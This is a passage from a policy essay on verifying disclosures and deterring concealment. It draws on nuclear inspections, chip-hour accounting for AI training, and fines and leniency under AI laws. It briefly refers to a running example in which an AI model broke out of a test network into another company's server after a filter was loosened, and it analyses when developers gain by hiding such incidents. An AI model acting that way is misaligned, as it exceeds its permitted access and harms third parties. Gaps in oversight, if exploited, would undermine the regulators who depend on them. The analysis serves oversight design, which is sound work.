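South Africa built six nuclear devices in secret and had made the core of a seventh when its government stopped production in November 1989. It took the devices apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation before its agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991. Its initial report, submitted that October, listed a large stock of this uranium. Observers correctly guessed its source, but the agreement did not oblige South Africa to explain it, as Kelley notes. The declaration may well have covered everything it had to, but it was not full disclosure, because for almost 17 months the government did not tell the inspectors that it had built nuclear weapons.

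Meanwhile, the inspectors tested the list of material. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records 22 missions and more than 150 inspections in under two years. In September 1992 the team reported finding no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but the uranium-235 balances at two enrichment plants did not add up. The smaller plant mattered more because it had made the weapons material. South Africa gave the team access to many thousands of operating records and to technical reports on chemical losses specific to this plant. These losses accounted for most of the gap. The team also used the records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and the result agreed with the declared amount.

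Most of this evidence came from the inspected party, which would normally make it weak. But it would be hard to invent thousands of entries afterwards, covering years of operation, that agree with each other and with the physical limits of the plant. Even so, the team wrote cautiously that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent.

On March 24, 1993, the president announced that the weapons had existed. Two members of the IAEA team happened to be in the country and visited some of the main weapons facilities the next day. The government had finished destroying much of the paperwork the day before the announcement. The surviving records included records of uranium transfers, brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and log books that showed how workers had built each weapon. The team found that the numbers on surviving components matched the log books. Nobody had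 recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal. The team could say only that it had no indication that substantial amounts of either were missing.

South Africa, the standard example of nuclear openness, opened every site that the inspectors asked to see, including some they had picked themselves, but it ruled out two subjects in advance. Inspectors could not investigate the program's foreign suppliers, because disclosure might have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in South Africa. They also could not ask about the military systems for delivering the weapons. Kelley reports that the limits seemed reasonable at the time and did not prevent a resolution.

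South Africa's government gained a good deal from its choice: it returned to ordinary inspections and kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, which it has used to produce medical isotopes. Libya, which gave up its program a decade later, was trusted less and had to surrender even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride. In return, South Africa gave up some secrecy, and under a separate arrangement American personnel destroyed much of its missile capability.

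The inspectors understood the scope of the dismantling within six months and had verified the initial report as correct by 1995, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) wrote that questions would remain, partly because the public had never seen the exact inventory figures.

Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it thoroughly. The inspectors did not always follow this lesson. The 1993 team warned that surviving drawings and parts could reveal how to build a weapon, and advised South Africa to destroy its remaining archive records after three months. In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost its own day-to-day files on the inspections. Some of them were found in 2008 and shredded.

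South Africa's case is only modest evidence that inspection makes governments disclose, because its government had already decided to give up its weapons and so had much less to hide than one that wanted to keep them.

### North Korea's declaration does not match the samples

In its initial report, submitted on May 4, 1992, North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium that it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. This process, called reprocessing, dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium and leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and keeps changing at known rates. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only once, samples of the plutonium and waste should have agreed with each other and with the reactor's declared history.

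North Korea's plutonium and waste samples did not match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992. The waste indicated that North Korea had produced plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium indicated that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. The analyses suggested that North Korea had produced plutonium in several operations. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the samples were like "two gloves which don't match," so there had to be two more gloves. But the samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

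The inspectors knew to look for waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Satellite pictures from another government drew their attention to two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear center. One was a building with a lower floor that inspectors had not seen on a short visit that September. The other looked like a waste store, and someone had recently covered it with earth and planted trees on it.

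North Korea replied that both sites were military and that the IAEA had no right to use information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not ignore relevant information from elsewhere. It also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets during a visit. In February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. The board based its finding on the refusal of access, since the inspectors had never been able to establish what was missing.

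According to a United Nations account, the United States persuaded North Korea in June 1993 to suspend its withdrawal and accept inspections at the seven sites it had declared. Those did not include the two sites that mattered most. The dispute then moved to the reactor's fuel, which North Korea was due to unload in 1994 and which held evidence that could disappear in the process. The IAEA asked North Korea to unload it in a way that would let inspectors reconstruct the reactor's history and estimate how much plutonium it had made. By late May, Blix was warning that his inspectors had not been able to take samples properly and were days from losing the ability to check, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994).

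Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program under inspection. Inspectors then stayed in the country continuously, but the IAEA later reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. The inspectors could see what happened at the frozen sites from 1994 on, but they could not reconstruct what had happened before.

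North Korea's concealment led to a formal finding of non-compliance, a Security Council resolution and years of suspicion. It also kept the inspectors away from the two sites, and within two years the government had an offer of reactors. The concealment failed in that everyone knew the declaration was wrong, but it was not clearly a loss for the government. South Africa earned more trust, though the two governments wanted different things.

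### What ten years of checking add

A yearly check that would probably miss an omission can still deter concealment if inspectors repeat it. Let *q* be the chance of discovery in one year. The chance of escaping for *n* years is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the overall probability of discovery is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, the cumulative risk is 41% after five years and 65% after ten. A manager might accept the risk for one year but not for ten.

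The formula assumes that the evidence survives, that the yearly chance does not fall, and that each year's check is independent of the others. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of discovery within ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% every year | 65% |
| 10% every year, but the records disappear after three years | 27% |
| 10% in the first year, then a fifth lower each year | 37% |
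| The inspector's method can never detect half of all omissions, and finds the other half at 20% a year | 45% |

In the third case, the total never rises much above 40%, however long the inspectors continue. In the last one, the chance of detection in the first year is still 10%, but repeating the check does not help with omissions the method cannot detect. Ten visits by people who all read the same type of log are less likely to find an omission than the simple formula implies.

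Keeping records longer can matter more than inspecting harder. If inspectors doubled the yearly chance of detection from 10% to 20% but the records still disappeared after three years, the total chance would be 49%. Keeping the records for ten years at 10% a year would raise it to 65%. Old records may also become more useful as methods improve and former employees start to talk, so the yearly chance can rise as well as fall. Anthropic's first scan of its old transcripts missed one of four incidents, and the company could find that incident later only because it still had the transcripts.

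### Checks that a company can see coming

In much of the United States, official air monitors measure particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. It was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped organize the reductions.

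Each monitor reading could have been correct, yet together the readings made the year look cleaner than it was. An inspector who visited an AI developer's test network in the first week of every quarter might have the same problem. Continuous monitoring avoids it but costs more. Random dates avoid much of it without extra visits, because the company has to behave every day as if an inspector might come. The American nuclear regulator chose continuous monitoring and has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

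A regulator can keep the date secret and still announce how much it will inspect. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this choice for AI operators that have to remove people's data from trained models on request. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, so the operator is tempted to do it loosely. Let ε measure the looseness, with zero meaning complete removal. The auditor runs *m* tests and imposes a fine *F* if the operator fails any of them. In the main version of the model,

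chance of detection = 1 − *e*^(−*m*ε)

More tests and looser removal both raise the chance of catching the operator. If each test costs *c* and the auditor wants the largest surplus of fines over costs, its best number of tests is ln(*F*ε/*c*) ÷ ε. With a fine of *F* = 20 and a cost of *c* = 1, the auditor runs 4.6 tests on average when removal is quite loose (ε = 0.5) and catches the operator 90% of the time. When removal is more careful (ε = 0.1), it runs 6.9 tests and catches the operator half the time. If ε is 0.05 or less, the expected fines don't cover the cost of testing, so the auditor runs no tests.

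When the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, it can't use that number to influence how thoroughly the operator removes data, so it runs only as many tests as the fines pay for. If it announces the number first, it can choose the number for its effect on the operator. Lin and colleagues prove that announcing always gives the auditor a better overall result, counting both net revenue and the value it places on thorough removal. But an auditor that cares enough about revenue announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator responds by removing data less thoroughly. An auditor that cares mostly about removal has no reason to cut the number and may announce more.

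The result depends on the auditor keeping its word and on the tests making independent errors. Lin and colleagues admit that the errors may not be independent when all the tests examine the same model. Their simulations used a classifier for handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, so the large percentage gains they report are little evidence about frontier developers. The argument about commitment applies more generally, and it is compatible with Zou's finding, because a regulator could publish how many inspections it will conduct each year and draw the dates at random.

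### Accounting for chips and training runs

Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, so chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the uranium that nuclear inspectors track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into checking that declared uses of computing are what the developer claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The paper covers agreements between countries and operations that use thousands of chips over several months, but much of the method could apply to a national regulator and a single company.

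In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. The developer then keeps a record of what the chips did, and inspectors try to confirm enough of it to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

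The reasoning behind the uranium-235 balance also applies to chip-hours. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer's register accounts for 6.9 million, and inspectors confirm these entries, leaving 300,000 chip-hours unaccounted for. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, the chips could have performed about 4 × 10²³ operations in that time. This is less than half a percent of the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would apply, so the data center could not have hidden a run of that size in that month.

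Confirming the entries is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match, but they would need the developer's code and data, and a computing facility that both sides trust to handle them. They could also compare the register with readings from power meters or from devices that record traffic between chips. Both methods have unsolved technical problems.

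Retained training records are easier to obtain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that developers keep code changes, meeting notes and logs of computing work, and hand over whatever inspectors select. A cryptographic signature made when a record is created would let inspectors check later whether anyone had changed it, but would not reveal records that nobody signed. The chip count helps inspectors find these, because every hour of computing should match a record, and they can ask about any hour that doesn't.

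Inspectors can use interviews to learn things that were never logged. In the running example, a colleague remembers that the team had loosened the network filter. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher considers interviews straightforward to introduce. How well they would work is uncertain because it depends on whether people who know about an omission can lie convincingly.

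The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one country can demand a visit at short notice to any facility in another, and the other country cannot refuse. No country has ever requested one. Governments may fear the confrontation, as they do with the IAEA's special inspections, or they may have had too little evidence to justify a request. The right could still deter some violations, but a developer that has seen it go unused for decades would probably discount it. Informal visits may prove more useful. Kelley was one of two inspectors whom the IAEA sent to Syria in February 2004 after the United States accused the agency itself of helping with a nuclear facility there. Syria invited them in, they resolved the matter quietly, and the accusation did not come up again.

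| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | That declared chips exist and stay where they are | Possible now with physical access, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Omissions that people know about | Possible now; effectiveness unclear |
| Retained records, disclosed on request | What the developer recorded at the time | Established in other fields; weaker evidence than auditors on site |
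| Challenge inspections | What is at an undeclared site | Legal precedent in chemical weapons, never used; a proposal for AI |
| Repeating a sample of declared computing work | That the register is accurate | Proposal; needs research and a trusted facility |
| Power sensors and devices on the network between chips | That the chips did only the declared work | Proposal; many of the devices do not exist yet |
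| Chips that report their own location or activity | Where chips are and what they ran | Some security features exist; not yet dependable against a determined state |
| Automated review of research code | Whether prohibited research is under way | Proposal; similar tools already look for software bugs |

The methods in the upper half of the table depend mainly on access and cooperation, while most of those in the lower half depend on technology that still has to be built or tested. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of development. One approach they called especially promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, and they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. In June 2026 Scher still placed methods for verifying what chips do among those that need significant research.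 For now, physical access has to substitute for much of the missing technology.

### Research that needs few chips

The 300,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example were far too few for a frontier training run but plenty for research. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half took fewer than eight H100-class chips to develop, or about 10²¹ operations. The unexplained chip-hours amount to more than 400 times that many operations, so accounting accurate enough to rule out a large training run can't rule out a small experiment. Scher also knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight such chips in the world.

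Nuclear inspectors have had similar difficulty with activities that involve no nuclear material. A company in Malaysia made parts for centrifuges that Libya wanted to use to enrich uranium. Kelley writes that the IAEA missed this entirely because its system tracked uranium and plutonium, and the factory handled only ordinary metal.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer that wants to use a new technique in a frontier model eventually has to test it on more chips. Inspectors could look for undeclared methods in the code for large training runs. They could also test new models for improvements that the declared research does not explain, though researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well enough to treat an unexplained improvement as proof of undeclared research.

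Inspectors can also get evidence from people, through interviews and reporting channels. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide have the skills to advance the frontier, which is few enough to make these methods useful. They would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, because a project could then continue with computing power and very few people who knew about it.

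Incidents can use as little computing power as experiments. The run in which the model entered another company's server might have used only a few chip-hours, and the developer could have accurately recorded it in the register as a programming test. An inspector could confirm from a chip count that the run took place, but would need the log, the other company's login records, or an engineer willing to talk to learn that the model had left the test network.

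## Penalties for concealment and leniency for self-reporting

Better records make an inspector more likely to find an incident that a developer did not report. Whether the risk of discovery persuades the developer to report depends on how much it would lose by reporting and how much more it would lose if it were caught concealing the incident.

### How large the penalty must be

As before, *D* is the harm to a developer when others learn of an incident, now in dollars and mainly through lost sales, lawsuits and repairs, and *p* is the probability that someone discovers an incident it conceals. After a discovery, the developer bears *D* anyway and also pays a penalty *F* for the concealment. Concealing therefore costs *p*(*D* + *F*) on average, and disclosing is cheaper when

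*F* > *D*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Suppose the break-out in the running example would cost the developer $40 million. The penalty then has to exceed $40 million if the chance of discovery is 50%, $160 million if it is 20%, and $360 million if it is 10%. Halving the chance of discovery more than doubles the penalty that a regulator needs.

The penalty also has to be larger when discovery comes later. If discovery would come five years from now and the company discounts future losses at 10% a year, a dollar lost then counts for about 62 cents today. At a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $282 million instead of $160 million.

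*F* includes every loss that results from the cover-up itself, so it can be larger than the fine. Customers may forgive a break-out but leave a supplier that hid one, and shareholders may sue. These losses could well exceed the fines in current AI laws, but a regulator can't set them or count on them.

### The fines in AI law

California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the amount depends on severity, and violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. If disclosure would cost a developer $40 million, and discovered concealment would cost the same amount plus a $1 million fine, concealment is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 40/41, or about 98%. Hardly any inspection could detect a one-time event that reliably.

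New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

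The table shows how likely discovery must be for disclosure to cost a developer less than concealment, assuming that disclosure costs 40 million in the fine's currency and that the developer expects any fine to be the maximum.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 98% |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 98% |
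| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 93% |
| New York's original bill, first violation | $10 million | 80% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | 73% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | 12% |
| California's vetoed SB 1047, first violation, model that took $1 billion of computing | $100 million | 29% |

Only the EU's fine is large enough to matter much to a big developer, and the Commission might not impose the maximum. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce it. If the company with €10 billion in turnover expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, disclosure would pay only if the chance of discovery were at least 57%.

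California's maximum fine of $1 million may be enough to make developers file routine paperwork. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls it "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. If filing a document costs $50,000 in staff time and does the developer no other harm, the fine makes filing worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. But the law's main concern is catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The maximum fine is a thousandth of that amount. Prosecutors could count several violations in one cover-up, but they would need 160 to reach $160 million.

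Whether a company gains by lying also depends on how the fine for a false statement compares with the fine for what the statement hides. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same ceiling for a developer of general-purpose AI that breaks the rules and for one that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information." For operators of other AI systems, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists ceilings of 1% of turnover for misleading the authorities and 3% for breaching the operator's main duties. Even if the authorities could impose both fines, a company that expected the full 3% for admitting a breach would gain by lying unless it thought discovery was more than 75% likely.

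### When honest developers pay too

Inspectors sometimes penalize a company that concealed nothing, for instance because they mistake unread logs for hidden ones.

Let *e* be the probability that an honest developer pays the penalty by mistake. Honesty then costs *D* + *eF*, and disclosure pays when

*F* > *D*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* − *e*)

With *D* = 40, a 20% chance of discovering concealment (*p* = 0.2) and a 2% chance of penalizing an honest company by mistake (*e* = 0.02), the penalty must exceed about $178 million, compared with $160 million if there were no mistakes. If mistakes are as likely as discoveries, no penalty can deter concealment, because an honest company is as likely to be penalized as one that conceals.

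Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that if the penalty for concealment is large enough that all guilty parties report themselves, everyone still penalized for concealment is innocent.

California has tried to limit such mistakes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 exempted statements from the ban on falsehoods if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. But a developer that concealed something can also claim good faith. Suppose the exemption lowers the chance of a wrongful penalty from 2% to 0.5%, but also lets a quarter of discovered concealers escape the fine. The penalty then has to exceed about $221 million, so the exemption makes concealment harder to deter. The EU's rule covers negligence as well as intent, which gives developers a reason to read their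 logs but leaves honest ones more exposed to penalties.

Wrongful penalties also affect whether a developer accepts inspection at all. It may be able to stay outside a regime by refusing to sign a voluntary accord or by keeping its product out of a market. Suppose joining is worth $60 million to the developer, perhaps because government customers require membership, and it expects to disclose one incident at a cost of $40 million. That leaves a gain of $20 million, minus 2% of *F* for wrongful penalties, so the developer joins only if *F* is below $1,000 million.

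A regulator in this example can choose any penalty between $178 million and $1 billion. The range shrinks quickly as mistakes become more common. If *e* is 5%, the penalty must exceed $213 million but stay below $400 million. If *e* is above roughly 7.7%, any penalty large enough to make members honest would also deter the developer from joining. A regulator that can't compel companies to join therefore has to investigate carefully before it can threaten large fines.

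### What a company can pay

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. Kaplow and Shavell derive the same result in their basic model. If the government raises the fine and lowers the chance of detection in proportion, offenders expect the same loss, but the government pays for fewer investigations. The best fine is therefore the highest possible one, which they suggest could be the offender's entire wealth.

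Even a large fine may not persuade a small developer to disclose, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $100 million and disclosure would cost $40 million, a 20% chance of discovery means that concealment costs the owners at most $20 million on average. They have a reason to disclose only if the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. If the company is worth $30 million, disclosure would wipe it out, so concealment looks better at any chance of discovery below 100%. A start-up that is running out of money may be in this position even though it has trained a dangerous model.

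Fines based on turnover are a weak deterrent for a laboratory that sells little but owns a very capable model. The EU's maximum fine for such a laboratory would be €15 million. A regulator could also require developers to buy insurance or deposit money in advance, or threaten to withdraw their permission to operate.

The fine also falls on the company rather than on the people who made the decision. A manager who hides an incident may have collected several years of bonuses and left by the time an inspector finds it. Prison could deter such managers. Kaplow and Shavell note that when people are better off reporting, the threat of prison can lead them to report without anyone serving a sentence. All the penalties in the table are civil or administrative fines on companies.

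### Lower fines for those who report

The penalty discussed so far applies only to concealment. But an incident often involves another violation, such as when the team broke a safety rule by loosening the network filter. A developer that reports the incident then risks a fine for that violation. Leniency means reducing that fine for developers that report themselves.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender pays *s* if the regulator catches it and a smaller amount *r* if it reports itself. If *p* is the chance of being caught, reporting is at least as good as silence when *r* is no more than *ps*. With a fine of $100 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the regulator would charge a company that reports itself $20 million. A company considering the violation expects to lose $20 million either way, so the discount doesn't make the violation more attractive.

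Self-reporting saves the regulator work because companies that have reported no longer need to be examined. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies break a rule and the regulator examines a fifth of those that haven't reported. It examines 200 companies if none report, but only 140 if all 300 violators do.

The saving is larger when everyone knows that an offense happened but not who committed it. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the July 2026 break-in, and a confession would have ended the search. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount should be large while investigators have little evidence and small once they have a lot. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have earned a large discount by coming forward on July 16 but only a small one on July 21, when Hugging Face already had one of OpenAI's server names. Disclosing the events of May and June would have earned a larger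 discount, because no outsider had connected them with the company.

Kaplow and Shavell's calculation leaves out *D*, the harm that disclosure does apart from any fine. If reporting costs *D* + *r* and silence costs *p*(*D* + *s*), then reporting pays only when

*r* < *ps* − (1 − *p*)*D*

With *s* = 100, *p* = 0.2 and *D* = 40, the right-hand side is −12. The regulator would have to pay the developer $12 million to report, so even waiving the fine completely isn't enough. If the fine for developers caught concealing were $200 million, the regulator could fine those that self-report up to $8 million. Leniency therefore requires a large penalty for concealment, unless the regulator can also reduce *D*, for instance by keeping reports confidential.

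Kaplow and Shavell observe that actual discounts for self-reporting are often modest, even when offenders have a good chance of escaping. They note that some offenders stay silent because they know their own offense is unusually hard to detect. A discount designed for an average case will therefore fail to bring out the incidents that inspectors are least likely to find.

### Correcting an old omission

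Suppose the developer in the running example missed its reporting deadline in March and is reconsidering the following year whether to report. Imposing the full penalty on late reports would give the company a strong reason to stay silent, while imposing no penalty would let it wait to see whether anyone notices.

One solution is a fine for late disclosure that rises with each year of delay but stays well below the expected cost of continued silence. The table is based on the assumptions that disclosure costs $40 million, the penalty for concealment is $400 million, and the chance of later discovery stays at 20%.

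| When the developer reports | Fine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| On time | None | $40 million |
| One year late | $10 million | $50 million |
| Two years late | $20 million | $60 million |
| Three years late | $30 million | $70 million |
| Never | $400 million if someone discovers it | $88 million |

Each year the developer does better by reporting than by never reporting, but it would have done better still by reporting earlier. Delaying a $40 million loss for a year saves just under $4 million at 10% interest, so the $10 million fine exceeds the saving. The developer might gain more by waiting until it has closed a funding round or launched a product, and the regulator would then have to recover that profit too.

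Developers have less incentive to disclose old omissions if the evidence disappears over time. When the chance of discovery falls to 10%, the expected cost of staying silent is $44 million, and any late fee above $4 million makes silence cheaper than disclosure. To offset this, the penalty for concealment has to grow over time. The EU's rule permits such an increase because the Commission must take the duration of an infringement into account.

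A developer that corrects a declaration because it has just found something new shouldn't be fined for reporting late. Honest errors are common in first declarations, as Blix said of nuclear ones. If every correction led to a fine, a company would wait until it was certain before reporting anything, delaying the first report, which the server's owner needs most.

Before a new inspection regime starts, a regulator might also offer a one-time amnesty for old incidents, so that developers can submit a complete first declaration. Developers may then expect another amnesty and delay disclosing later incidents until it comes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoids some of this problem by offering special terms to companies that have recently bought a facility and want what it calls a "clean start." The new owner usually had no part in the old violations, and few companies would sell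 a facility just to qualify for leniency.

### What companies reported to the EPA

Since 1995, the EPA has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Its Audit Policy divides a fine into an "economic benefit" component, which recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and a "gravity" component, which punishes the violation. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit pays no gravity component if it reports the violation within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The company must also come forward without prompting, cooperate and prevent a recurrence. A company that meets these conditions but finds the violation some other way gets 75% off the gravity component.

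By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 self-reported violations with those that the agency had found by its usual methods between 1994 and 1999. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17.0% of the others. One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The fines before any discount also suggested that self-reported violations were less serious.

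The penalty condition explains part of this pattern. Disclosing a missing form does a company little harm, so a reduced penalty is enough to get it reported. But illegal emissions can lead to lawsuits that the EPA has no power to waive. The policy's own terms also contribute, because they exclude violations that caused or could cause serious harm and those that a company detected through legally required monitoring. The second exclusion would be a problem in an AI law that required developers to monitor their test runs, because most of the incidents they found would not qualify for leniency.

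A penalty discount also attracts companies that don't meet its conditions. In 2022, the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls for checking whether self-reported violations were eligible for the discount (Kirkland, *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*).

### Whether the companies behaved better afterwards

A company might report minor violations and then be no more careful than before. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this with 19,986 American facilities, of which 688 had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. They matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, then compared how the groups changed.

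After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank ruptures, than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often. Both changes came from facilities with clean records over the previous two years, which had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections. Neither change was statistically significant among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action.

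The matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the facilities still chose whether to disclose. A new manager who took safety seriously might have reported old violations and repaired the tanks in the same year. The release figures also come from the facilities' own reports to the government, so some of the drop could be due to incomplete reporting, which would be harder to notice with fewer inspections.

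In *Turning Themselves In*, the same researchers found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for attention. They found some evidence that state laws granting immunity also increased disclosure, but no evidence that laws keeping audit documents out of court did. Other research on the Audit Policy has found no link between inspections and disclosure, so the effect of enforcement remains uncertain. If the effect is real, it fits the formula, since a company that has recently dealt with inspectors probably estimates a higher *p*.

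### Cartels and pilots

When companies secretly fix prices together, any of them can report the others. In 1993, the US Department of Justice revised its leniency policy so that the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began automatically avoided criminal prosecution, as did its cooperating employees. Every member then had to worry that another would confess first.

Researchers can count only the cartels that investigators discover. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller therefore used a model to infer the effects of leniency from changes in the number of discoveries over time. If leniency helps investigators detect existing cartels, discoveries should rise soon after the reform. If it also discourages companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Miller found both changes in two decades of federal cartel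 cases. His estimates imply that the rate of detection rose by 62% and the rate of formation fell by 59%.

The timing is good evidence that leniency worked, but the exact figures depend on the model. Miller had no comparison group of cartels outside the reform, and antitrust enforcement changed in other ways during the 1990s. Congress also reduced *D* for cartel members in 2004 by limiting the private damages that a successful leniency applicant must pay if it cooperates with the victims.

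A developer that conceals a break-out usually has no partner that could confess first. The closest equivalent is an employee, but Angelucci and Han observe that leniency schemes for employees are rare, while schemes for companies often protect the staff involved as well. An AI law could create a race between the company and its employees by offering leniency only to whichever reports first, but this might also lead managers to tell fewer people about incidents.

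American aviation gives stronger protection to people who report safety problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

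NASA receives tens of thousands of these reports each year, so the arrangement clearly persuades people to report. Its effect on flight safety is harder to determine. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 government audit which found that, almost three decades after the reporting program began, the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating its effectiveness. The number of reports also doesn't indicate how many incidents people didn't report.

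In the running example, the developer could safely report that its model entered another company's server, because the rule protects inadvertent violations and the developer didn't intend the intrusion. But the team loosened the filter deliberately, so the rule wouldn't protect the developer if it reported that. Its lawyers might advise it to report the intrusion and leave out the loosened filter that made it possible.

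### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

Critics of leniency worry that a company will take more risks if it can escape punishment by confessing. Kaplow and Shavell answer that a company that reports should still pay roughly what it would have expected to lose by staying silent. Regulators often waive the whole penalty, however, and in those cases the critics' worry is reasonable.

Suppose a safety shortcut saves a developer $60 million and has a 50% chance of being discovered. The fine is $200 million, and the developer loses another $40 million if the violation is disclosed, whether it is caught or reports itself. Without leniency, the shortcut has an expected cost of $120 million, so the developer follows the rule. If self-reporting waives the entire fine, the developer can take the shortcut, report it and lose only $40 million, for a profit of $20 million.

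The EPA's approach fixes this by waiving the punishment but still taking back what the company saved. The developer would pay $60 million plus the $40 million cost of disclosure, so the shortcut would no longer be profitable. Excluding repeat violations further limits abuse. However, fewer companies will report, because reporting costs them more.

However, a single discount can't suit every company. Leaving *D* aside, suppose all companies pay $20 million if they report a violation and $100 million if a regulator catches them. A company with a 50% chance of discovery would expect to lose $50 million by staying silent, so leniency makes its violation cheaper. A company with a 5% chance would expect to lose only $5 million, so it still doesn't report. Lowering the penalty for reporting to $5 million would bring in the second company but reward the first even more. Regulators can reduce the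 problem by refusing discounts to companies that already have reason to expect an inspection.

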